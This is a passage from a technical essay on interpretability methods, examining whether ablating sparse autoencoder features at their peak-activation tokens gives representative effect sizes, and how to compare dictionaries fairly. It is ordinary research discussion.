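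Noël's main worry, that two SAEs can be compared at different tokens, applies to any rule that chooses tokens by an SAE's own activations, even if not every study ablates at the peak. It applies to averaging over firing tokens, because a matching feature in another SAE may fire on a somewhat different set. Noël's experiments compare each SAE's strongest tokens with shared positions, so they don't show how much the problem would affect an average over all firing tokens. A position fixed in advance, as in Gao and colleagues' method, or a prompt chosen by hand is the same for every SAE, although the matching feature may not be active there.

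## The case for measuring where a feature is strongest

There are good reasons to use an SAE's own activations to choose the token for ablation, even though this causes problems when researchers compare dictionaries. The most basic is that a feature is inactive on almost every token, and ablating it there has no effect.

### Most tokens have nothing to remove

Noël trained SAEs that keep 82 of 16,384 features active per token, so the average feature fires on 0.5% of tokens. In the published dictionaries, Noël's median feature fires at 103 positions in a corpus of 196,608 tokens, or about one token in 1,900. The two figures come from different SAEs, and one is a mean while the other is a median, but both imply that a typical feature is inactive on nearly all tokens.

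At a token where the feature is inactive, $a_f(t) = 0$, so ablating it leaves the model's output unchanged and every readout is exactly zero. If a feature fires on one token in 1,900, a researcher who ablates it at 100 random tokens has a 95% chance of getting only zeros. They would need about 5,700 random tokens for a 95% chance of hitting the feature at least once. Sampling whole passages doesn't help much, because firings cluster. Noël traced one feature that fired at more than 50 positions in one sequence and at none in another.

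Averaging over random tokens has the same problem. The invented feature from earlier has a total KL divergence of 3.2 across its 100 firing tokens. The average over all 200,000 tokens in the corpus is 0.000016, which mostly reflects how rare the feature is.

If a feature is inactive at a token, ablating it is certain to leave the output there unchanged only if the researcher ablates it at that token alone, because edits at earlier tokens can affect the output through attention. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), zero ablation had a non-negligible effect in 548 cases. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the final token, the only position the study's probe reads.

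*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a forum post by Udell, describes an experiment that ran into the sparsity problem. Udell installed an SAE at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and gave the model the text "Copyright (C". At the last token, Udell ablated every feature one at a time, recorded how this changed the features one layer up, and linked the strongest effects into chains. One chain seemed to be about text inside brackets, and others about words beginning with C or about acronyms. Udell then ablated the bracket chain while the model read a new sentence about the programming language Lisp, in which a closing bracket was again a likely continuation, and the model's predictions for several kinds of closing bracket changed. But when Udell ablated features in hundreds of random snippets of web text and averaged the results, the averages showed only noise.

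The noise is slightly puzzling, since subtracting inactive features should give zeros. Some of the features may have been active in some of the snippets, or the procedure may have disturbed the model in another way. The experiment still supports measuring features in contexts where they are active. It doesn't specifically support measuring them at their maximum-activation tokens, because Udell chose the Lisp sentence to suit the chain and did not look for those tokens.

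### A stronger activation gives a bigger push

Among the tokens where a feature does fire, the argument for choosing the strongest is that the edit is largest there. Let $z_v$ be the logit of next token $v$, and let $g_v(t)$ be the rate at which it changes as $h_t$ moves along the feature's direction $d_f$. For a small edit, ablation changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_v(t) \;\approx\; -\,a_f(t)\, g_v(t) .$$

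If $g_v(t)$ is about the same wherever the feature fires, the effect is proportional to the activation and is largest at the peak.

For KL divergence, the argument is stronger. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't go lower, so its slope at that point is zero and the first-order term vanishes. The leading term is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p'_t) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_f(t)^2 \, \mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p_t}\!\big[g_v(t)\big] ,$$

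where the variance is over possible next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. Doubling the activation therefore roughly quadruples the KL divergence, as long as the edit is small.

Researchers may need the larger effect they get by measuring where a feature is strongest. Even at features' strongest tokens, Noël found that ablating a single feature changed the model's top-ranked next token in only 1.7% to 11% of measurements. A language model gives the same output each time it runs on the same text, so small effects don't get lost in random variation as they would in recordings from a brain cell. But researchers still have to distinguish these effects from rounding error and from the effect of removing any other active feature.

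The argument is weak because $g_v(t)$ depends on the context. A feature with activation 20 at a token where $g_v$ is 0.01 changes the logit by 0.2. At a token where its activation is 10 and $g_v$ is 0.05, it changes the logit by 0.5. Choosing the token with the highest activation maximises only one factor in the product, and Noël found that activation barely predicts effect among the tokens where a feature is strongest.

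The linear approximation also gets worse as the edit grows, so it is least reliable at the peak. Udell tested the approximation by scaling one layer 3 feature's activation up and down and watching one feature in layer 4. The response was almost linear, with a single jump. This result is encouraging but covers only one pair of features.

First-order estimates have done less well in broader tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared them with real interventions on the connections between a model's components. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects. For one connection they examined closely, the effect levelled off as the edit grew. Their interventions replaced activations with those from another input, so the results may not apply to zero-ablating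 SAE features.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures how zero ablation affects the next layer's SAE features. Most ablations changed which features the next layer's TopK SAE selected. A standard linear prediction, which misses these switches, had an error of 0.842, while a prediction that allowed for them had an error of 0.050. When the edit only reduced the activation to 0.9 of its value, few features switched and both predictions were accurate. Some of this nonlinearity comes from the next layer's SAE, because TopK either keeps a feature or drops it. The model's outputs may respond more smoothly.

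Nonlinearity can also be a reason to measure at the peak. Suppose an attention head gives 99% of its weight to one earlier token. Lowering that token's attention score by 1 reduces its weight to about 97%, but lowering it by 5 reduces it to 40%, so a change five times as large has about 35 times the effect. A weak activation might therefore barely change the attention pattern, while the strongest one disrupts it. Gradient estimates can miss such cases because the slope is nearly flat before the edit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites earlier work on this problem and notes that researchers still consider it an open question whether the first-order approximation is adequate.

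### Cost and a fair test of the label

Measuring at the peak also takes only one run of the model per feature. For an SAE with 16,384 features, of which 82 are active per token, ablating every firing separately would take about 16 million runs on a corpus the size of Noël's.

This is a good reason not to measure everywhere, but a weaker reason to stop at one token. Noël measured up to six tokens per feature on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers can also use gradients to estimate many effects at once. *SAGE* (2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every connection in a model's computation, although the true effects may not be linear.

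The other argument for ablating at the peak is that it better tests the feature's label. Labels usually come from the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, so the label should fit the text at the peak but may not fit where the feature fires more weakly. If an ablation has no effect at a weaker firing, the label may be wrong, the model may not use the feature, or that firing may be incidental. If an ablation has no effect at the peak, fewer of these explanations are plausible.

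Testing a label on the example that suggested it is only partly circular, because the label comes from when the feature fires, while the ablation measures the feature's effect on the output. For example, a feature could fire only on words about cold weather and still have no effect on the predictions that follow them.

### An ablation test at the peak

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the convention openly. They predict a feature's role from the model's weights, without looking at any text. They put a feature's decoder direction through the two steps that turn the final residual stream into logits, a normalisation and a multiplication by a matrix $W_U$:

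$$\ell_f = \mathrm{Norm}(d_f)\, W_U .$$

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the feature should promote the tokens with the highest scores. For one feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B, these tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "frozen".

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings, the model represents those tokens similarly, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. They drew 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the prompt with the highest activation from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature dashboards, and cut it off after the token where the feature fired most strongly. They then zero-ablated the feature and recorded the change in the logit of its highest-scoring token.

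For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction within 5% of the same length. They found such a control for 51 to 99 features per layer.

Across the 16 layers, removing a semantic feature changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, while removing its control changed it by 0.02 to 0.12. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The table gives the medians for four of the layers.

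| Model and layer | Logit change, semantic feature | Logit change, control | KL divergence, semantic feature | KL divergence, control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.818 | 0.0391 | 0.0230 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.129 | 0.0312 | 0.3782 | 0.0005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.212 | 0.1094 | 0.0677 | 0.0035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.643 | 0.0938 | 0.1227 | 0.0017 |

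The logit comparison favours the semantic feature by design. Liu and Deng measure the logit of the token that this feature should promote, and there is no reason to expect the control to affect it. They also selected the semantic features because they pointed clearly to particular tokens. The effects are largest in late layers, perhaps because little computation remains there that could alter a feature's direct contribution to the logits. Noël found an extreme example of such a contribution, a feature that promotes the letter "k" and had 12 times the effect of the next most powerful feature.

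The gap between semantic features and controls is also large in KL divergence, which doesn't favour any particular token. But Liu and Deng ablated each semantic feature at its maximum activation and each control at whatever activation it had at another feature's peak, so the semantic features may well have received larger edits.

The squared term in the KL approximation gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the median KL divergences differ by a factor of 19. If both directions were equally potent, an activation about 4.4 times as high would produce that difference. A feature could easily be that much stronger at its peak than a control is at an arbitrary firing. At layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, the activation would have to be about 27 times as high, which is harder to believe. These estimates apply an approximation for small edits to ratios of medians, so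 they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that unequal doses explain more of the gap in some layers than in others.

Rounding may be another practical reason to prefer large edits. In all eight Gemma layers, the median logit change for the controls is a multiple of 1/128, to the precision given. This would make sense if the software stored logits at limited precision. Logit changes much below 0.01 would then often be rounded to zero.

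Liu and Deng also used strongly activating prompts to test features that should steer attention in the next layer. Some should affect which earlier tokens a token attends to, and removing them changed the predicted attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing controls did. Others should affect how strongly later tokens attend to the token where the feature fires, and for these the ratios were 9 to 37. This second effect appears at tokens after the peak, so reading the logits only at the peak token could miss it.

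Liu and Deng wanted to know whether predictions from the weights hold when the model runs. Ablating each feature at its peak gives one favourable example per feature, which is a reasonable start for that purpose. They did not ablate the same features at tokens where activation was weaker, so their results don't establish how typical those examples are.

### Unequal doses

The larger edit at the peak is a problem when a researcher wants to compare features. If one feature peaks at 15 and another at 4, ablating both at their peaks makes a much larger edit for the first. Noël sorted features into ten groups by how often they fire. The median size of the edit was 3.60 in the rarest group and 14.76 in the most frequent, about four times as large. Taking the maximum could produce some of this difference by itself, because a feature that fires more often has more chances to reach an unusually high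 value.

In one of Noël's comparisons, correcting for dose reversed the result. Noël asked whether the rarest features in a trained dictionary had larger effects than features of similar frequency in an untrained dictionary with random directions. One group had 40 features and the other had 35. Noël divided the effect of each trained feature by the effect of each random one and took the median of these ratios.

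For the raw KL divergence, the ratio was 0.683 (95% confidence interval 0.459 to 0.961), so the trained features appeared to matter less. When Noël divided each effect by the size of its edit, the ratio rose to 1.687 (1.171 to 2.498), so the trained features appeared to matter more, even though the features and measurements were the same.

The two results are compatible because the edits in the random dictionary were larger, by a factor of about 2.5 if one simply divides the second ratio by the first. They had more effect in total but less per unit. The samples are small, and the raw result only just excludes a ratio of 1, so neither figure is strong evidence about trained dictionaries in general. Still, the reversal shows that differences in raw effect can partly reflect differences in activation strength.

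Noël's remedy is to report the effect per unit of edit size, but KL divergence isn't quite proportional to edit size. Dividing by size corrects too little for small edits, where KL divergence grows with the square of the size, and can correct too much for large edits if the effect levels off, so no single divisor works for every feature. A researcher could instead remove the same fixed amount from every feature, but for a weakly active one this would overshoot zero and leave a negative contribution, which the SAE never produces.

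Normalising also changes what is measured. The raw effect measures how much the model's prediction depended on the feature's whole contribution at that token, while the effect per unit of activation measures how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction. A feature that matters because it is usually very strong will look less important after normalisation, even though the model does depend on it. Reporting both numbers takes almost no extra work.

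### Controls with the same activation

Another option is to leave the effects unadjusted and compare them with those of similarly active features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this for groups of features in Gemma-2-2B. For a given task, such as copying a sequence or applying a made-up rule, they took the features active on at least 90% of the prompts and removed them all at the final token. They repeated this with 20 random groups of the same size, matched for how often the features fire and how strongly on average.

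In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a list and give the associated label. Removing nine features of a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random groups reduced it to 93.6% on average. Removing the targeted features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but the gap was sometimes small. With a ReLU SAE on the copying task, accuracy was 95.7% after the targeted ablation and 98.3% after the random ones.

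McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues used the same kind of control on Llama-3.3-70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They pushed the model off topic by strengthening an unrelated feature, and found that it sometimes interrupted itself and gave a better answer. Zero-ablating 26 features linked to this behaviour reduced its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features matched for frequency and average strength gave a rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original rate, so the reduction was not just a general effect of removing active features.

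These controls would need adjusting for an ablation at a single peak token. Two features can both average 3 when they fire while one peaks at 8 and the other at 40, so the control has to match the activation at the token where the researcher removes the feature. In Liu and Deng's design, this would mean adding activation to the matching criteria, but fewer features would then have a suitable control.

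The choice of comparison can change the conclusion even when the edit stays the same. Researchers had found that replacing a model's internal state with an SAE's reconstruction changed its predictions by a suspiciously large amount compared with other disturbances. Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* used a better baseline, and the effect no longer looked abnormal. The paper also found that features had larger effects in SAEs with fewer active features per token. This makes sense because each active feature then accounts for more of the reconstruction, but it adds another difference in the size of the edit when researchers compare dictionaries.

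### The beginning-of-text marker

A search for the maximum is also sensitive to outliers, such as the large, badly reconstructed vector at the marker that opens each text. A common measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar{h} \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and using the average vector every time scores 0. Noël measured a score of 0.863 for one dictionary from Gemma Scope, Google's published collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. Including the first position of each sequence changed the score to −3.5. A single position in each sequence was enough to make the dictionary look far worse than no dictionary at all.

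Noël reports this as a reconstruction score, not an ablation effect, but the marker could spoil a peak measurement. A feature that responds to the marker's unusually large vector may well have its highest activation there. Nothing comes before the marker, so the model's state at that position is the same in every text. The researcher would then measure how the feature affects the model's prediction of the first word of an unknown text, and many unrelated features could have the same peak.

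The solution is to drop such positions before searching for the maximum. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses SAEBench, explains that in all its evaluations the benchmark excludes beginning-of-text markers, end-of-text markers and the padding added to short sequences. Noël also advises checking that the explained variance is as expected, since a very low score can mean that a marker was not excluded.

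### An effect somewhere, but no upper limit

If the researcher has excluded special tokens and used a fair control, a large effect at the peak shows that the feature matters at one token at least. Writing $E_f(t)$ for the size of the effect at token $t$,

$$\max_t E_f(t) \;\ge\; E_f(t^*_f) .$$

If ablating a feature changes the model's output at even one token, that refutes the claim that the model never uses the feature. Looking for such a token at the feature's maximum activation takes little compute.

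A feature doesn't necessarily have the same effect elsewhere as it does at the token where it is strongest. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features in many contexts and compared the resulting changes across all the logits. Removing a given feature always changed the model's internal state in the same direction, but for most features the direction of the output change varied. Later layers combine the edit with the rest of the context, so removing the same feature can make different words more likely in different sentences.

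A small effect at the peak isn't enough reason to dismiss a feature, because the feature may have a larger effect where it fires more weakly. The effect at the peak is a lower bound on the feature's largest effect, and the two are equal only if no weaker firing has a larger effect. Suppose a feature helps the model predict "York" after "New". It might fire most strongly in an article that has already mentioned New York ten times, where removing it would make little difference because the model could copy the name from earlier in the text. At the first mention of the city in another article, the feature might be weaker but much more important.

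Backup components can also hide a feature's role. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a model prefers one answer to another by a margin of 1, and removing either of two components reduces the margin by ½. The preferred answer stays the same, so each component looks dispensable to a researcher who checks only the answer. Yet replacing either component's value with its value from an input that calls for the other answer switches the model's choice. Measuring the logit difference would reveal the loss of ½, but it would miss the effect of a removal that another component fully made up for.

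Near-duplicate features are an obvious source of backups in an SAE. If these backups were the main influence on the results, features with close duplicates should have smaller effects when ablated. Noël instead found a weak positive correlation (0.22) between duplicate similarity and effect size in a Gemma Scope dictionary, and no clear correlation in two SAEs trained for the study. One possible explanation is that SAEs devote several similar features to the concepts that most affect the model's output, which would hide any loss of effect caused by the duplicates.

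## Whether the strongest activations represent the weaker ones

A researcher who ablates a feature at its peak token and reports the result as the feature's effect assumes that the feature does much the same thing at the other tokens where it fires. This assumption is wrong if the feature's effect at those tokens is similar in kind but much smaller, or if the feature responds to different material when it fires weakly and so changes different predictions.

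### One large effect and many small ones

How much a group of tokens contributes to a feature's total effect depends on the number of tokens as well as on the effect at each one. If group $b$ has $n_b$ tokens with an average effect of $\bar{E}_b$, its share of the total is

$$\text{share}(b) = \frac{n_b\,\bar{E}_b}{\sum_c n_c\,\bar{E}_c} .$$

For the invented feature, this gives:

| Activation | Tokens | KL divergence at each | Total | Share |
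|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 28% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 56% |

Ablating the feature at its peak has 25 times the effect of ablating it at a weak firing. But there are ninety weak firings, and together they account for more than half of the total of 3.20. (The total adds up 100 separate ablations. Removing the feature everywhere in one run could give a different number.)

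The same arithmetic applies to real features. The peak supplies more than half of a feature's total effect only if its effect is larger than that of all the other firings combined. Noël's median feature fires at 103 positions, so the effect at its peak would have to be more than 102 times the average effect at the other 102. If KL divergence grew with the square of the activation, as it roughly does for small edits, the peak activation would have to be about ten times the typical (root-mean-square) activation elsewhere. More text makes this threshold harder to reach, because ten times as much text of the same kind should contain about ten times as many firings, while the highest activation will probably rise only a little.

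### Measured shares in an image classifier

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured such shares for real units. These were channels of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, not SAE features or parts of a language model. They are the same kind of unit as the feature maps that Morcos and colleagues removed. Oikarinen and Weng call each channel a neuron and use its average value over an image as its activation.

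They set one channel at a time to zero and ran the classifier on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For channel $k$ and image $x$, they defined the impact as

$$I_k(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)\big] .$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k(x)$ is a score divided by the classifier's total number of correct answers. The score is 1 if the classifier gets the image right only with the channel, −1 if it gets it right only without it, and 0 otherwise. $\Delta L_k(x)$ is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss. The impact is positive if the channel helped.

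They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel, and calculated what share of the total absolute impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|} ,$$

where $D$ is the set of images and $x_{(1)}$ is the one with the highest activation. If every image mattered equally, $TI_k(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The table gives averages over channels.

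| Top images by activation | Number of images | Share of impact, all channels | First layer | Last block of layers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.258% | 0.054% | 0.319% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 1.52% | 0.319% | 2.01% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 10.2% | 2.74% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

The two smallest groups match the sets of images that existing tools use. MILAN, an automatic method for describing neurons, uses a neuron's top 15 images, and another method, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100. The top 15 images account for about 0.25% of a neuron's impact.

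An image in the top 15 has 8.6 times the impact of an average image, so strong activations go with strong effects, but they are rare. Oikarinen and Weng's description of impact as spread "quite evenly" across all inputs fits the first layer, but in the last block the top tenth of the images carries 39% of the impact and the bottom half only 15%.

Because the formula uses absolute values, many small changes in opposite directions can add up to a large share, even though they cancel in the overall loss. The same can happen with KL divergence.

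### Carrying the test over to SAE features

These percentages don't transfer directly to SAE features, because those features fire so rarely. Noël's median feature fires on about 0.05% of corpus tokens, so the top 0.2% would include every firing and account for all of the feature's single-token effect. Even the top 0.03% would be 59 tokens, more than half of the firings. A fair repeat would rank only the tokens where the feature fires and measure what share of the effect comes from the strongest one, or the strongest tenth.

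No one appears to have published such a repeat, although it would take only around 10,000 runs of the model for 100 features that each fire about 100 times.

The closest evidence comes from Noël, who measured the effects of features from six SAEs at up to six tokens per feature and split the variance in effect into its sources. Differences between tokens of the same feature made up 67.4% of the variance, more than differences between features, differences between SAEs and their interaction combined. Activation size, activation rank and position in the sequence together explained only 0.5% of this token-to-token variance.

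Noël picked all of these tokens for their high activation, so the sample includes no weak activations and covers only a narrow range in which to see any link between activation and effect. The result still raises doubts about the peak-token convention, because it suggests that the effect at the peak is a poor guide even to the effect at the next few strongest tokens.

Cho and colleagues report that in the lowest quartile of activation, ablating a single-token feature still lowered the logit of its word more than ablating random control features of similar strength. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.27 to 0.43, which means that in a randomly drawn pair, ablating the single-token feature lowered the logit more roughly 64% to 72% of the time. The main text does not make clear whether the quartile consists of individual weak activations or of features that activate weakly. In either case, the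 result shows that weak activations can matter, but because it compares different features, it doesn't measure how much of a feature's effect comes from its weak activations.

### Different content at different strengths

Oikarinen and Weng also found units that respond to one thing when strongly active and to another when weakly active. They divided each channel's activation range into eight equal bands and checked which classes of image fell into each. Channel 140 fired on birds in every band, but the kind of bird varied with the strength of activation. Channel 136 fired on snow and skiing at the top of its range and on dog-like animals lower down. Ablating channel 136 only on its top image would show its role in recognising winter sports but not its role in recognising dogs.

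Descriptions that focus on the top of the range predicted the channels' behaviour poorly. In the last block of ResNet-50, predictions from three existing methods had average correlations of only 0.09 to 0.19 with the real activations on held-out images, while descriptions fitted to the whole range reached 0.29 and 0.38. Oikarinen and Weng then replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones and measured the change in loss. On a scale where 1 is a perfect substitute and 0 is no better than always using the channel's average, the existing methods scored about 0.02 or less. The whole-range descriptions scored 0.04 and 0.07, which means they still missed most of what the channels contribute.

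The strongest examples also depend on which texts are available. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the language model BERT on sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They took one vector per sentence from the model's final layer and treated each entry in it as a neuron.

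In each collection of text, the sentences with the highest activations for neuron 221 suggested a clear meaning, but that meaning differed between collections. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. Those from the novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

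To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's top sentences or random ones. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both found a pattern 80% of the time, compared with 14% for random sets. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in BERT's vector space showed patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a coherent list of top examples is not evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit.

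Bolukbasi and colleagues mostly blame the geometry of the vector space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents.

Some patterns carried over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues tracked how often words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. It moved steadily in the same direction in both the novels and the question-answering passages for about 6% of pairs, roughly twice what two unrelated collections would produce by chance.

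They did not ablate anything, so applying their findings to ablation is an inference. A peak token also comes from one corpus, and the effect measured at that token may be specific to that kind of text. Noël, for example, ran every evaluation on Wikipedia articles, and the same features could peak on quite different material in novels or code.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial reply. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. Their top prompts come from the Pile, which combines many datasets, and each set of top prompts included text from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. SAE features may be less vulnerable, because training pushes them to stay inactive on most text, while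 BERT's neurons and random directions take some value on every sentence. One could test this by finding the token where each feature peaks in each of several corpora, then ablating the feature at all of those tokens.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used human annotators, but GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons were also based on the examples that activated them most strongly. Huang and colleagues tested these neurons by intervening on them. They grouped neurons with similar explanations, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and chose tasks that depend on the concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. When they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another prompt, the answer changed to match that prompt about as often for neurons picked by explanation as for neurons picked at random, except for numbers, where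 neurons picked by explanation did better. They never found a task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer this way.

Huang and colleagues got much better results with a different selection rule, which picked neurons that were strongly active on the relevant words in the test prompts and weakly active on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Activations therefore contained information about what the neurons do. Some of it may have been lost in the choice of top examples and some in GPT-4's wording, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. But this rule also used the words on which a neuron is weakly active, which a list of top examples leaves out.

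SAE features can also fail to fire on texts similar to those that activate them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Flaws in the new texts do not obviously explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

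When a feature does not fire where expected, a different feature may be active. Bricken and colleagues found five places where their main Arabic-script feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Ablating only the main feature will therefore not show how the model handles "al-", whichever tokens the researcher chooses.

### What the upper range can and can't support

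Bricken and colleagues designed their evaluation to account for weak activations, and found SAE features more interpretable than neurons across activation levels. Their annotator scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median feature interval scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. Stronger intervals matched the overall interpretation better than weaker ones.

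The Arabic-script feature shows the same gradient. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Weak firings on other text could mean the SAE learned a direction slightly off from the ideal one, a possibility Bricken and colleagues raise for features in general.

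*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests how interpretability varies with activation strength, using an intruder task in which a judge has to spot the one text on which a feature does not fire. Accuracy was up to 20% higher with texts from the top tenth of a feature's activations than with texts from the bottom tenth. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 0.75 even in the weaker tenths.

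In another version of the task, the feature also fired on the intruder text, but at a strength from a different tenth of its range. Judges did little better than chance when the two tenths were close together and improved as the gap widened, but they never did as well as when the feature didn't fire on the intruder. A feature's strongest activations therefore seem to resemble its fairly strong ones closely, and its weakest ones less. The task compares texts and doesn't measure the effect of ablating the feature.

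Some researchers now choose examples from across a feature's activation range. To help people judge explanations of SAE features, *DECODE* (2026) shows 20 texts per feature, five from each quarter of its activations. However, even the top quarter can consist mostly of weak activations. For the invented feature, 15 of the 25 tokens in the top quarter would have an activation of 2.

Bricken and colleagues also argue that interpreting strong activations correctly matters most, because they affect the model's predictions more. In their one-layer model this relationship is nearly exact, since a feature's contribution to the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. For deeper models, they say the claim rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments and is guaranteed only for sufficiently small activations.

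This argument is about the effect at a single token, but an activation level's share of the total effect also depends on how many tokens activate the feature at that level. Bricken and colleagues account for this with an "expected value plot", in which they multiply each activation level by how often it occurs. For the Arabic-script feature, most of the resulting total comes from Arabic text.

The middle column below shows the same calculation for the invented feature. The last column uses squared activation instead, which is closer to how KL divergence behaves for small edits.

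| Activation | Share of measured KL divergence | Share weighted by activation | Share weighted by squared activation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| 10 | 28% | 31% | 54% |
| 2 | 56% | 62% | 22% |

With squared weights, the ten strongest tokens account for 78% of the total, so concentrating on the upper range could be reasonable for such a feature. The strongest token alone never accounts for as much as a quarter. The argument therefore supports measuring at many strong tokens rather than singling out the strongest.

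Ablating the Arabic-script feature at its peak activation would probably still show the right kind and direction of effect, though it would exaggerate the size. Nearly all the text above an activation of 5 is in Arabic script, and ablating the feature at about half its top strength hurt the same kinds of predictions, but less. However, Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this feature because it was easy to analyse.

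Weighting by activation also assumes that the model is about equally sensitive to the feature at every token. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* separates out this assumption. With $a$ for the activation and $g$ for this sensitivity (the earlier $g_v(t)$, but for any readout), the average effect of ablation is, to first order,

$$-\mathbb{E}[a\,g] = -\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \mathrm{Cov}(a, g) .$$

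The covariance term is missing from any calculation that multiplies average activation by average sensitivity. Relative to the product of the averages, its size is

$$|\mathrm{corr}(a,g)| \cdot \mathrm{CV}(a) \cdot \mathrm{CV}(g) ,$$

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. Rare firing makes $\mathrm{CV}(a)$ large. For a feature that fires at constant strength on one token in 1,900, it is about 44. If $\mathrm{CV}(g)$ is 1, a correlation of just 0.05 then makes the covariance more than twice as large as the product.

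Most of that comes from the difference between tokens where the feature fires and tokens where it doesn't. Among the invented feature's 100 firing tokens, $\mathrm{CV}(a)$ is only about 1, so the covariance stays smaller than the product unless sensitivity varies a lot and follows activation closely. Weak firings matter more than their activations suggest if sensitivity is higher there, and less if it is lower. Finding out which is true for a given feature requires ablating it at some of its weak firings.

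## Comparing dictionaries that peak at different tokens

Researchers often ablate features in order to compare SAEs, for example to find out whether a new training method produces features that matter more to the model. Under the peak-token convention, each dictionary then has its own peak for what may be the same feature:

$$t^{(k)}_f = \arg\max_{t \in C} a^{(k)}_f(t) ,$$

where $k$ labels the dictionary. Switching dictionaries can therefore move the measurement to a different token in a different article, without the researcher having decided to move it.

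Suppose a feature peaks at token $s$ in dictionary 1 and at token $t$ in dictionary 2. With $E_k$ for the effect of ablating dictionary $k$'s version of the feature, the reported difference is

$$E_1(s) - E_2(t) = \big[E_1(s) - E_1(t)\big] + \big[E_1(t) - E_2(t)\big] .$$

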